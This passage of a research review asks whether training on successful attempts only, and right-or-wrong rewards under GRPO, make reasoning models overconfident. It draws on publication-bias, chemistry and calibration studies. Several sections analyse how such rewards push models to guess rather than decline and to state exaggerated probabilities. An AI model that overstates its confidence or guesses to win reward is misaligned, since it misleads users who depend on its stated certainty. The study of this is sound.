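*Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2024) found that published accuracies fall as studies get larger in papers on models that diagnose brain disorders from scans or speech, though a model's accuracy should rise or level off as its developers collect more data. Saidi and colleagues suggest that this happens partly because accuracy estimates from small studies vary widely and researchers publish the high ones. They suggest that researchers also tune their models, often unintentionally, on the data they later use to test them.

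The researchers then tried to correct for the publication filter. They assumed that true accuracy follows a smooth learning curve, that noise and overfitting both shrink with the square root of the sample size, and that teams publish only results above some cutoff. Under those assumptions, truncated regression, a method for data with one end cut off, recovered the true curve in simulations without knowing the cutoff. It did less well on real papers. For diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from scans, it estimated a ceiling of 88% accuracy, and a later study with a sample of more than 85,000 reported 91%, which is within the margin of error. The estimate for schizophrenia also held up. For autism, the method estimated 87%, with a margin from 80% to 93%, but a later study with a sample of about 1,000 reported 75%.

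When this correction works, it is because the bias changes predictably with sample size, so comparing small and large studies gives information about the missing results. The kept solutions to a single mathematics problem give no such information, because the pass rate cancels out of their distribution.

### Chemistry models trained with and without failures

Chemists mostly publish reactions that worked, and models that predict reactions learn largely from those publications. Raccuglia and colleagues (2016) instead used their own laboratory's old notebooks, which recorded both failed and successful attempts to grow crystals of vanadium compounds. They trained a model on both to predict whether a recipe would work, then tested its recommendations with 34 organic ingredients new to the model. According to the magazine ChemistryViews, 89% of the model's recipes succeeded, compared with 78%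 of the recipes that experienced chemists chose.

Researchers often cite this result as evidence for training on failures, including Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* and Ding (2026) in *Scaling Science*. But the experiment compared a model with human chemists, who could draw on their own memories of failure, so it doesn't show how the same model would have done without training on the failed reactions.

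Schrier and Norquist, two of the chemists involved, later wrote in *Rolling the dice again* that a model trained on reactions that nearly all succeed won't be able to predict the conditions that lead to failure. *Guiding materials discovery using reaction informatics*, a conference abstract on the same line of work, reports that excluding failed experiments produced overconfident models. Training only on successes might also make a reasoning model overconfident, but this effect is much easier to produce in a model that only predicts success or failure. If every training example is a success, nothing in the data would lead such a model to predict failure. A reasoning model has other sources of information about its chances of success, including its pretraining.

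In *Machine Learning for Chemical Reactivity* (2022), Strieth-Kalthoff, Sandfort and colleagues took data on four common organic reactions and either increased the experimental error, reduced the sampling, or deleted the negative results. They then measured how well models trained on the altered data predicted reaction yields. ChemistryViews reports that experimental error had the smallest effect, while the lack of negative results was fundamental. This is better evidence than the crystal study because the researchers changed only the data. It concerns accuracy, though, and a failed reaction is one of the outcomes a yield model has to predict. A reasoning model has to produce solutions, so without failures in its training data it could stay accurate and still misjudge how often it fails.

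A more recent experiment used a language model and a training method closer to those used for reasoning models. In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) started with a model trained on about 400,000 patented reactions to predict a reaction's product. They wanted to improve it on a narrow family of reactions in which an atom such as bromine attaches to a ring of carbon atoms. The model must predict where on the ring the atom goes. The researchers had 220 correct training examples and made 748 negative ones by moving the atom to a wrong position. To imitate a field where successes are rare, they also built a version of the training set with only 22 correct examples and all 748 negatives.

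They compared two ways of using this data. Fine-tuning trained the language model to imitate the correct examples and ignored the incorrect ones. For reinforcement learning, they first trained a simple classifier on both kinds of example to tell correct products from incorrect ones. The language model then proposed products and was rewarded based on how the classifier labeled them, so the failures affected the language model only through the classifier.

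| Correct examples | Fine-tuning on successes | Reinforcement learning with 748 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| 220 | 68.5% | 63.2% |

With 22 successes, fine-tuning did not improve on the starting model, while reinforcement learning gained nearly four points. With 220, fine-tuning beat reinforcement learning by more than five points. Negative examples helped when there were too few successes to imitate, but they were a poor substitute for more successes. The differences are small in absolute terms, since 3.6 points is about six of the 164 reactions in the test set. The results also varied with how the researchers split the data, and a weak classifier limited the learning in one of the five splits.

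The ordering didn't reverse in a second dataset, from real laboratory screening. Toniato and colleagues counted a reaction as a failure if its yield was 1% or less, and they fine-tuned the model on the new data before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did better with few successes (64.4% against 61.0% on the validation data) and with many (89.1% against 87.7%). However, both experiments changed the training method along with the data. Running reinforcement learning with a reward built without any failures would have separated their effects. Without that run, we can't say how much of the gain came from the negative examples.

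Data that include failures can be biased too. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, trained one set of models on 467 reactions that chemists had chosen, including failures, and another on 370 reactions with the same organic ingredients but randomly chosen conditions. On 110 new reactions, the best model trained on the random reactions was right 79% of the time (AUROC 0.80), despite having less data, while the best model trained on the chemists' choices was right 69% of the time (AUROC 0.64).

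The two models disagreed on 23 of the 110 reactions. In every case the model trained on human choices predicted failure and the other predicted success, and success was the correct prediction 16 times. The chemists had mostly used familiar conditions, almost always with the same acidity, so their notebooks held little evidence about other conditions. As a result, the model trained on their choices predicted failure too often, even though nobody had removed any failures from its data. Training data can misrepresent the chances of success because of which experiments people try, as well as which results they keep.

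### Language models and the missing null result

Language models learn partly from the published literature, and several researchers argue that they absorb its bias. In the largest relevant study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science and extracted the puzzle each one addressed, along with the background facts. They then asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses without seeing those in the preprints. They invited the preprints' authors to rate the models' hypotheses, and 5,259 scientists supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

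A classifier searched all the hypotheses for substantive nulls, which are predictions of no effect where people might expect one. Human authors made such predictions in only 0.8% of papers, and every model made them far less often. In 90.6% of the papers where human authors had predicted a null, none of the models did. Giving the models more of the paper to read didn't close the gap, and systems that could search the web rarely proposed a null either.

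Bao and colleagues suggest that the file drawer is one possible cause, since models are rarely trained on reports of effects that turned out not to exist. They also consider post-training, which can make models too agreeable. But base models, which haven't had post-training, didn't consistently propose more nulls, which counts against it as the main cause. The file-drawer explanation remains untested, because nobody has trained comparable models on literature with and without null results. Part of the gap also has a simpler explanation, which is that scientists often write their hypotheses after seeing preliminary results, and a scientist who has already seen an effect fail to appear has good reason to predict a null.

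Even if the file drawer is to blame, reluctance to predict that a drug has no effect is different from overconfidence about one's own answers. A second finding in the study is closer to calibration. Bao and colleagues asked language models to rate the hypotheses on the same nine-point scales the scientists used. The scientists gave weak ideas low scores, while the models rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists'. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points. Models that rate ideas this way can't do much to pick out the ones that will fail, though the study can't show whether a lack of failures in the training data caused the problem.

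Bao and colleagues also found that the share of medical and social-science abstracts with no null statement had been falling for years but rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If AI caused the rise, future models will be trained on a literature with even fewer null results. But they didn't identify which papers used AI, and research topics changed over the same period.

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, tries to put a number on the bias that models inherit, and calls it the null result gap:

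null result gap = share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful − share of published hypotheses that are true

The measure is calculated like overconfidence, with the literature's claims in place of a model's confidence. For psychology, Chauhan gets a gap of 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. The 0.36 comes from a project in which teams repeated 100 psychology studies and got the original result in about 36% of them. For the 0.92, Chauhan assumes that 92% of the literature presents its hypotheses as successful. That is plausible, and using the 96% that Scheel and colleagues found would raise the gap to 0.60. The bigger uncertainty is whether replication is a good stand-in for truth, since a replication can miss a real effect.

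Chauhan's other gaps, about 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology, are even rougher. The drug discovery estimate draws on a report that scientists could reproduce only 11 of 53 landmark cancer studies. Chauhan describes all three gaps as order-of-magnitude estimates and says the fields aren't representative, because they were chosen for their unusually well-documented replication records.

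The argument continues with an estimate of how much an automated research system would amplify the gap. Such a system retrieves papers, writes a synthesis and then evaluates its own ideas, and Chauhan assigns a multiplier to each stage:

1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18

No one has measured these multipliers in a working system. Chauhan chose them as cautious guesses from related research, such as evidence that language models overgeneralise when they summarise papers, and shows that a multiplier of 1.1 at every stage would still give a product of 1.33. But the definition requires each multiplier to be at least 1, so the calculation cannot represent a pipeline that reduces the bias. It describes how amplification would compound if it happened at every stage, but isn't evidence that it does.

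Lee proposes an experiment to test whether a biased literature makes language models overestimate success. It would give models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, ask for the probability that each succeeded, and compare the answers with the outcomes. Lee expects the models to assign too high a probability of success to the trials that failed, and expects showing a model only successful trials to make its predictions worse. Lee reports no results. The experiment would need trials that finished after the models' training data ends, because the models may otherwise reproduce outcomes from that data. It would also need to compare the models' average prediction with the overall success rate, because even a well-calibrated forecaster gives some failed trials a high chance of success.

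### How far the analogy holds

Ding treats the findings of Franco and colleagues and of Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues as examples of the same mechanism, in which models learn from an "outcome-filtered experimental distribution". Rejection sampling fits that description. A model trained only on 48 correct solutions gets no information about how many other attempts failed or what those failures looked like. A doctor who reads only about 48 apparently successful antidepressant trials has the same problem.

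Researchers seldom describe the ideas they abandoned on the way to a result, even in papers that report the result honestly. Bisht and colleagues argue that a model therefore can't learn from a corpus of successful conclusions when to abandon a hypothesis. They point to simulated research tasks in which language models extended known results but failed to notice anomalies that should have made them give up a hypothesis. This behaviour fits their argument, but a model could also fail because the reasoning is hard or because its training rewarded persistence.

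A significance filter keeps estimates that happened to come out high, so the published estimates tend to be too high, whereas an answer checker keeps answers that are correct. The mathematics in the training data is therefore sound, even though the data don't show how often the model fails. If a model solves an equation once in a hundred attempts, the kept solution is as correct as one from a model that solves it every time.

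The main exception is an attempt that reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning, which is the nearest thing in training to a lucky significant result. Suppose sound reasoning always gives the right answer, and unsound reasoning gives it by luck with probability g. If a fraction s of all attempts is sound, then

share of kept traces with unsound reasoning = (1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)

For a multiple-choice question with five options, g is about 0.2. If 90% of attempts are sound, only 2% of the kept traces are lucky, but if 10% of attempts are sound, 64% of the kept traces are lucky. If the answer is harder to guess, say g = 0.01, those shares fall to 0.1% and 8%. As with small studies of weak effects, the filter does the most damage when real success is rare and chance success is likely. Some developers, including Tencent, guard against this by having a second model check the reasoning.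 Weak software tests also let broken code into the training data as a success, much as the journals presented 11 of the unsuccessful antidepressant trials as positive.

Developers also own their file drawer. Turner and colleagues needed a regulator's files to find the missing trials, whereas a developer who samples 30 attempts at a problem has all 30, including the failures, and could record the pass rate at almost no extra cost. That would supply the missing denominator, provided the developer also kept the unsolved problems. If the record covers only solved problems, a version of the significance filter comes back. For a problem with a true pass rate p and n attempts, the average recorded pass rate, given at least one success, is

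p / (1 − (1 − p)^n)

If a model's true pass rate on a problem is 10% and it makes four attempts, its average recorded pass rate is 29% when the data includes the problem only if at least one attempt succeeds. With 30 attempts, the average falls to 10.4%. Larger samples reduce this overestimate for the same reason that larger studies do. Even a complete record would cover only the problems the developer chose to try, and the same limitation made Jia and colleagues' model too pessimistic.

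The studies of publication bias also measure the scientific record, not what its readers believe. Turner and colleagues showed that the journals exaggerated the success of antidepressants, but didn't ask whether doctors were fooled. Readers who know that failed studies often go unpublished can discount what the journals report, and working scientists have their own failures to learn from. Lee argues that senior scientists owe much of their judgement about which directions are dead ends to years of unpublished failure. Likewise, a developer can show that a training set contains only successes without showing that the model trained on it has become overconfident. Showing overconfidence requires measuring the model's confidence, which the chemistry experiments with reported accuracies didn't do.

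Reinforcement learning further weakens the analogy with publication bias. A model trained only by imitation is like a student who has read the journals but never worked in a laboratory. Under RLVR, the model makes its own attempts and learns from some of its failures. But when every attempt in a group fails, those failures still go unused, like unpublished studies.

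## Does training for correct answers make reasoning models overconfident?

Under RLVR, a model learns from its failed attempts whenever they share a group with a successful one. If the model still becomes overconfident, the absence of failures from training can't fully explain it. Another possible cause is the reward, which usually depends only on whether the final answer is right, however confident the model was. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, by contrast, removes every failure but trains by plain imitation. Comparing models before and after each stage gives some evidence about whether the missing failures or the reward matters more, although developers usually change the data, the reward and the length of the reasoning together.

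### When a guess costs nothing

Suppose a checker gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −L for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is

p − L(1 − p)

The expected reward for answering is above zero when p > L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% when L = 1, 75% when L = 3, and 90% when L = 9. When L = 0 the threshold is zero, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know", and no guess has a lower one. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, argue that right-or-wrong rewards encourage models to put correctness ahead of honesty.

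Penalising wrong answers doesn't help unless declining scores better than being wrong. Wang and colleagues give +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. A checker that only compares final answers will also give −1 to "I don't know", so the confidence above which guessing beats declining falls back to zero. Under GRPO, changing the score for failure from 0 to −1 has no effect, because subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation produce the same advantages either way. In a group with one lucky guess, five wrong answers and two refusals, the guess gets an advantage of +2.65, and the refusals get −0.38, the same as the wrong answers.

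The threshold concerns whether a model should answer, not how confident it should sound. A model could guess, add that it is 1% sure, and receive the same reward as if it had claimed to be certain. Not penalizing wrong guesses therefore encourages models to stop declining questions, but doesn't by itself encourage them to overstate their confidence.

### What GRPO did to one model's confidence

Ma and colleagues measured Qwen3-8B's confidence while training it with GRPO on math problems, with its long-reasoning mode switched off. Over about 120 steps, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

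Training replaces wrong answers with right ones, so average confidence is expected to rise somewhat even if the model's confidence in right answers and in wrong answers stays the same. If right answers average 90% confidence and wrong ones 80%, correcting ten of every hundred answers raises the average by one point. But accuracy rose by at most 15.6 points on any of Ma and colleagues' mathematics benchmarks, so this effect alone could add ten points of confidence only if the model had started out at least 64 points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. The model must also have become more confident in its right answers, its wrong answers or both.

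Whether it became more overconfident is less clear. Ma and colleagues track overconfidence with positive calibration error (PCE), which is ECE restricted to the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. These are their averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Source of confidence | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
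| Token probabilities | After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated by the model | Before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated by the model | After GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

ECE fell for both kinds of confidence. PCE fell for stated confidence but rose for token probabilities, and Ma and colleagues emphasise this increase. The increase is hard to interpret. Their formula for PCE adds up some of the terms in ECE, so PCE can't be larger than ECE, yet after GRPO they report a PCE of 0.362 and an ECE of 0.248. They may have averaged over only the answers in overconfident bins, in which case PCE could rise even as overconfident answers became rarer.

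The confidence curve is inconsistent with the table too. Ma and colleagues say they measured the curve on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, where the trained model was right about 40% of the time. Average confidence above 0.98 would make the ECE at least 0.55, but they report 0.370 from token probabilities and 0.515 from stated confidence. The curve probably comes from a different set of answers or a different measure.

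The fall in AUROC is better evidence of harm, since a rise in accuracy doesn't automatically improve it. After training, the model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. But when Ma and colleagues ran the same comparison on programming problems, AUROC rose on all three benchmarks. In a larger model, Qwen3-14B, GRPO lowered ECE on all five mathematics benchmarks. Their results show that in mathematics GRPO can make a model more confident and worse at picking out its mistakes, but they don't show that confidence generally grows faster than accuracy.

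### Does the reward force a model to be certain?

Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that overconfidence follows from the structure of RLVR. For a single problem, the quantity that training maximises is the pass rate:

pass rate = sum of the probabilities of all correct attempts

They overstate their result when they say that any optimal solution gives probability 1 to a single correct attempt unless training includes a term that rewards variety. Suppose a problem has three correct solutions. A model that writes them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time has a pass rate of 100%, and so does a model that always writes the first. The linear programming theorem they rely on guarantees only that at least one optimum puts all the probability on a single attempt. Their appendix acknowledges that every distribution over correct attempts achieves the same value, so the reward allows a model to collapse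 onto one solution but doesn't require it.

A model that has reached any of these optima is also right every time on that problem, so complete confidence would be justified. Overconfidence appears only when the certainty carries over to problems the model gets wrong. Ma and colleagues argue that it does carry over, because a small change in a question barely changes the model's probabilities but can change the right answer. This is plausible, but the proof doesn't show how often it happens.

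Training dynamics can explain why a model might collapse anyway. In the simplest case, each possible solution has its own adjustable score, and a higher score means a higher probability. The average update to a solution's score is

probability of the solution × (its reward − pass rate)

Suppose a model writes correct solution A 20% of the time, correct solution B 10% of the time and wrong solutions otherwise. Its pass rate is 0.3, so an update raises A's score by 0.2 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.14 and B's by 0.07, each multiplied by the learning rate. The gap between A and B grows with every update, although both are correct. Sampling adds to the imbalance, because 43% of groups of eight samples don't include B, and in those groups only A can be reinforced. The updates stop when the model always succeeds. By then B may be rare, but not necessarily gone.

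Experiments have found this kind of narrowing. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that reinforcement learning can collapse a model's outputs towards a pattern that was already dominant after pretraining. It also describes work by He and colleagues (2025), who found that GRPO tends to reinforce solutions that were already likely, and that adding a reward for unlikely correct solutions widened the range of solutions again.

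A model's writing can become narrower, though, without the model becoming more certain of its answers. If it settles on one standard way to lay out solutions, each token becomes easier to predict, so confidence based on token probabilities rises even if the model is no better or worse at telling whether its answer is right. This could help explain why Ma and colleagues saw PCE rise for token probabilities but not for stated confidence.

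### How a division in GRPO exaggerates forecasts

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) traced one form of overconfidence to a specific step in GRPO. They trained models to predict events that involve chance, such as the result of a noisy biological experiment. The model states a probability, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. This reward is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the model earns the most on average by stating the true probability, but GRPO still produced very overconfident forecasts.

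This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a group contains three forecasts, 70%, 80% and 90%. GRPO scores all three against the same observed outcome. If the event happens, the rewards are ln 0.7, ln 0.8 and ln 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If it doesn't, they are ln 0.3, ln 0.2 and ln 0.1, which are much further apart, with a standard deviation of 0.45.

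| Forecast | Reward minus mean, event happens | Reward minus mean, event doesn't happen | Average advantage without division | Average advantage with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.128 | +0.501 | −0.002 | −0.78 |
| 80% | +0.005 | +0.096 | +0.023 | +0.08 |
| 90% | +0.123 | −0.597 | −0.021 | +0.70 |

The averages weight the two outcomes by 80% and 20%. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the honest forecast has the highest average advantage. The 90% forecast's rare large losses outweigh its frequent small gains. Dividing makes the small gains about ten times larger but the large losses only about twice as large. The 90% forecast then has a much higher average advantage than the honest one, so training pushes the model towards it.

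The effect feeds on itself. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, show that for large groups, the division makes the model aim for a distorted target, in which each outcome's true probability is divided by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome and the results are rescaled to add up to one. If the model's forecasts cluster tightly around some value, this works out as

odds of the new target ≈ true odds × odds of the current forecast

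An event with a true chance of 80% has odds of 4 to 1. If a model already forecasts 80%, training pushes it towards odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. Once it forecasts 94%, the target becomes 64 to 1, or 98.5%. Unless the true chance is exactly 50%, the forecasts move towards 0% or 100%.

Bereket and Leskovec saw this in a simulation with 20 categories of question, each with its own hidden chance of a "yes". The model could state any whole percentage from 1 to 99. After training with GRPO, it predicted 1% for every category with a true chance below half and 99% for every category above. Removing the division by the standard deviation cut its ECE from 0.239 to 0.002. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disrupting a given gene would strongly affect a cell, using results from a large CRISPR gene-editing experiment. On new genes, the same change cut ECE from 0.292 to 0.036 and raised AUROC from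 0.69 to 0.72, while accuracy hardly changed. Models trained with PPO and RLOO, which also don't divide by the standard deviation, were well calibrated too, so reinforcement learning on outcomes doesn't have to cause overconfidence.

Ye and colleagues applied the same fix, leaving out the division, to a forecasting agent. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to search dated news articles and state probabilities for 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. To test the fix, they trained matching versions with and without the division under two proper scoring rules. With the division, the probabilities got steadily worse, while the accuracy of the model's top choice stayed about the same. Most of the damage was to calibration, and in these runs the forecasts were too extreme. Ye and colleagues note that with more than two outcomes, the division can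 also flatten the probabilities or shift them from one outcome to another.

This mechanism doesn't explain the changes Ma and colleagues measured in ordinary GRPO. When problems have fixed answers and rewards are right-or-wrong, dividing by the spread of rewards multiplies every advantage in a group by the same number. This changes how much each problem counts but not which attempts are favoured. The exaggeration arises when a model states probabilities, the reward scores them, and the spread of rewards depends on the outcome of a chance event.

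### Evidence that reasoning models are better calibrated

Several comparisons of released models suggest the opposite. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning versions from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. On six datasets, the models rated their confidence in their answers on a ten-level scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The published results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical on every dataset, probably because of a copying error. Leaving one of them out would still give 27 out of 30.

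Better accuracy doesn't explain why the reasoning models are better calibrated. On trivia questions, where reasoning helps little, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was about as accurate as Qwen's ordinary chat model (73% against 72%), but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.042 against 0.129. On another set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was seven points less accurate than the ordinary version but still had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC.

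R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is an important case because it learned by imitating the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek built by rejection sampling. A model can evidently train mostly on successes and still be better calibrated than an ordinary chat model. This doesn't show that filtering out failures is harmless, because the chat model had its own post-training and nobody trained a version of R1-Distill with the failures left in. But if filtering does harm calibration, other effects of learning to reason can outweigh the harm.

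Yoon and colleagues looked for those effects by editing the model's reasoning before it stated its confidence. On the trivia questions, they got these results:

| Reasoning the model could see | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Hedging phrases removed | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Alternatives and backtracking removed | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" from the model's reasoning made it overconfident, but it could still tell right answers from wrong ones. Removing the alternatives it had considered and the steps it had retraced damaged both its calibration and its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Some developers make similar cuts when they delete failed branches from training traces. This experiment made the cuts after training, so it shows that the model uses these alternatives and retraced steps to judge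 its answer, but not that training on shortened traces would weaken its ability to do so.

Ordinary chat models also benefited from reasoning this way. When Yoon and colleagues showed GLM-4 three examples of slow reasoning, its ECE on trivia fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Since the model's weights hadn't changed, the improvement came from the reasoning.

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the effects of imitation from those of reinforcement learning. It compares an ordinary chat model with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and with Skywork-32B, which other developers made by training R1-Distill further with reinforcement learning. The table gives the ECE of each model's stated confidence.

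| Benchmark | Chat model | Imitation | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (mathematics) | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.183 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.411 | 0.217 | 0.174 |
| SuperGPQA (science) | 0.446 | 0.352 | 0.298 |
| LiveBench (logic puzzles) | 0.472 | 0.152 | 0.074 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 |
| FreshQA (factual questions) | 0.438 | 0.483 | 0.442 |

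Imitation greatly improved ECE on the reasoning benchmarks, but much of the improvement came from higher accuracy, which rose from 10% to 66% on AIME. The effect of reinforcement learning is harder to attribute to accuracy. Skywork was 14 points less accurate than R1-Distill on AIME, yet its ECE was lower and its AUROC was higher, at 0.928 compared with 0.813. A pair of 14-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern in ECE, and across both sizes reinforcement learning raised AUROC in six of eight comparisons on reasoning benchmarks. These results are nearly the opposite of what Ma and colleagues found in mathematics.

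On factual questions, imitation made calibration worse, and reinforcement learning recovered some or nearly all of the loss. The reasoning models also declined far fewer questions, so their calibration might have been worse because they attempted harder ones. Tu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this study, compared the models only on factual questions that both had attempted. ECE still rose with imitation, from 0.591 to 0.640. The student was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces, and it may have learned to copy that model's confident recall without knowing the same facts. DeepSeek-R1 answered 30% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, while the student answered 7%. Neither study tests this explanation.

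### Longer reasoning and expressions of doubt

Even if reasoning improves calibration, longer reasoning can worsen it. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) gave models statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and asked how much confidence, from low to very high, the panel's scientists had assigned to each. They did the same with expert ratings of whether substances cause cancer. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings became more overconfident as it was allowed to think for longer, and beyond a modest amount of thinking its accuracy fell.

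These ratings are the model's guesses about experts' confidence in a claim, not its confidence in its own answers. A model could rate a doubtful claim too highly while reporting low confidence in that rating. Comparing models also gives a different picture from comparing thinking times. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, overrated the climate statements by an average of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 3, while the older, non-reasoning Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o overrated them by 0.23 and 0.28. The results fit fairly well with those of Yoon and colleagues, who found that calibration improved during a model's normal reasoning but not reliably when they forced it to continue past the point where it would have stopped.

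Longer reasoning also contains more expressions of doubt, but these don't necessarily show better self-knowledge. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15,282 reasoning traces from 15 models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Reasoning models expressed uncertainty three to seven times as often as comparable models without reasoning training. Text-only models were 14 percentage points less accurate when they expressed uncertainty than when they didn't.

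That gap could arise because hard problems produce both doubt and errors. To rule this out, Nyandwi and colleagues had Qwen3-4B attempt each of 250 mathematics problems eight times, then compared attempts at the same problem. With reasoning switched on, attempts that expressed uncertainty were right about as often as those that didn't (a difference of 0.6 points). In the ordinary chat version, uncertain attempts were right 9 points less often than the others. The reasoning model expressed uncertainty more often, but this didn't help identify which of its attempts had failed. Its attempts that included a self-correction were 27 points more accurate than those that didn't, which fits the benefit Yoon and colleagues found from backtracking.

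The same study found that traces whose tone matched the strength of their reasoning were almost always correct, and that reasoning training didn't make such traces more common. GPT-4o judged the tone after seeing the correct answer, which may have inflated the first result by making it more likely to call confidence justified when the answer was right. Counting expressions of doubt is less open to this bias.

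Much of this hesitant language may come from imitation. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) reports, in a review of earlier work, that models trained on another model's traces use words such as "wait" far more often than models trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. A student model can pick up the phrasing without the judgement that prompted it. Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, report that reasoning models are often overconfident even when their responses express uncertainty.

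Final answers also give readers little warning of errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models were not asked how sure they were, and they hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were therefore more likely to be wrong, but three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. The strength of the wording separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56.

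### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Ma and colleagues tested one model before and after reinforcement learning, with long reasoning switched off and training responses capped at 3,000 tokens. Yoon and colleagues compared models that reason at length with models that don't. The reward could make a model more confident, while long reasoning could give it better grounds for judging its answers. Both findings would then be correct, and a released reasoning model would show the net effect of the two.

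The difficulty of the questions matters as much. Yoon and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B rarely stated a confidence below 55%. A model with such a narrow range will look well calibrated on questions it usually gets right but poorly calibrated on questions it usually gets wrong. Its ECE was 0.04 on trivia, where it was right 73% of the time, and 0.20 on factual questions, where it was right 49% of the time. In Zeng and colleagues' test on SimpleQA, it was right 7% of the time and its ECE was 0.70. Its average confidence was probably about 70% to 78% in all three tests. Studies that choose different questions can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

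Wang and colleagues found that overconfidence rose on some benchmarks and fell on others after training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of R1-Distill with GRPO and measured confidence with a probe, a small network trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer would be right. Overconfidence (PCE) rose on the AIME problems, from 0.089 to 0.108 for 2024 and from 0.155 to 0.195 for 2025. It fell on the other mathematics benchmarks, except one where it was already zero, and fell sharply on programming, logic and science. On the easiest mathematics benchmark, calibration got worse because confidence was too low. A probe measures what can be predicted from the model's internal activity, which may be quite different from the model's statements about itself, so these figures don't directly contradict either Ma and colleagues' or Zeng and colleagues' results.

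Most of this evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, which are far less capable than today's best. Ye and colleagues' forecasting tests include a larger and more recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, at two effort settings. They used a version of the Brier score that adds up the errors over every possible outcome, so lower is better. The model scored 0.624 on one set of events and 0.497 on another at high effort, compared with 0.656 and 0.564 at low effort. More effort seems to have produced better probabilities, although the margins of error overlap. The model could search for news at both settings, so some of the difference may come from finding better evidence at high effort. The high-effort forecasts were also more accurate on both sets, and the Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration.

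## Can models predict which tasks they will fail?

To predict whether it will solve a task, a model has to estimate its pass rate, which success-only data don't show. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) measured how overconfident these predictions were, how well they distinguished tasks the model would solve from tasks it would fail, and how well models used them to decide what to attempt. Newer models have since surpassed the GPT, Claude and Llama models they tested.

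### Estimates before a coding task

Barkan and colleagues' first experiment used 1,140 short Python tasks from the benchmark BigCodeBench. They asked each model how likely it was to solve a task in one attempt, and warned it that failing later would be a very serious mistake. The model then attempted the task in a separate prompt. The researchers switched hidden reasoning off because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate.

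Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, though most still did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable GPT and Llama models were no less overconfident than weaker ones. More capable Claude models were steadily less overconfident, and their AUROC seemed to be rising, but most Claude models were still worse at separating successes from failures than several GPT and Llama models.

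### When failure costs money

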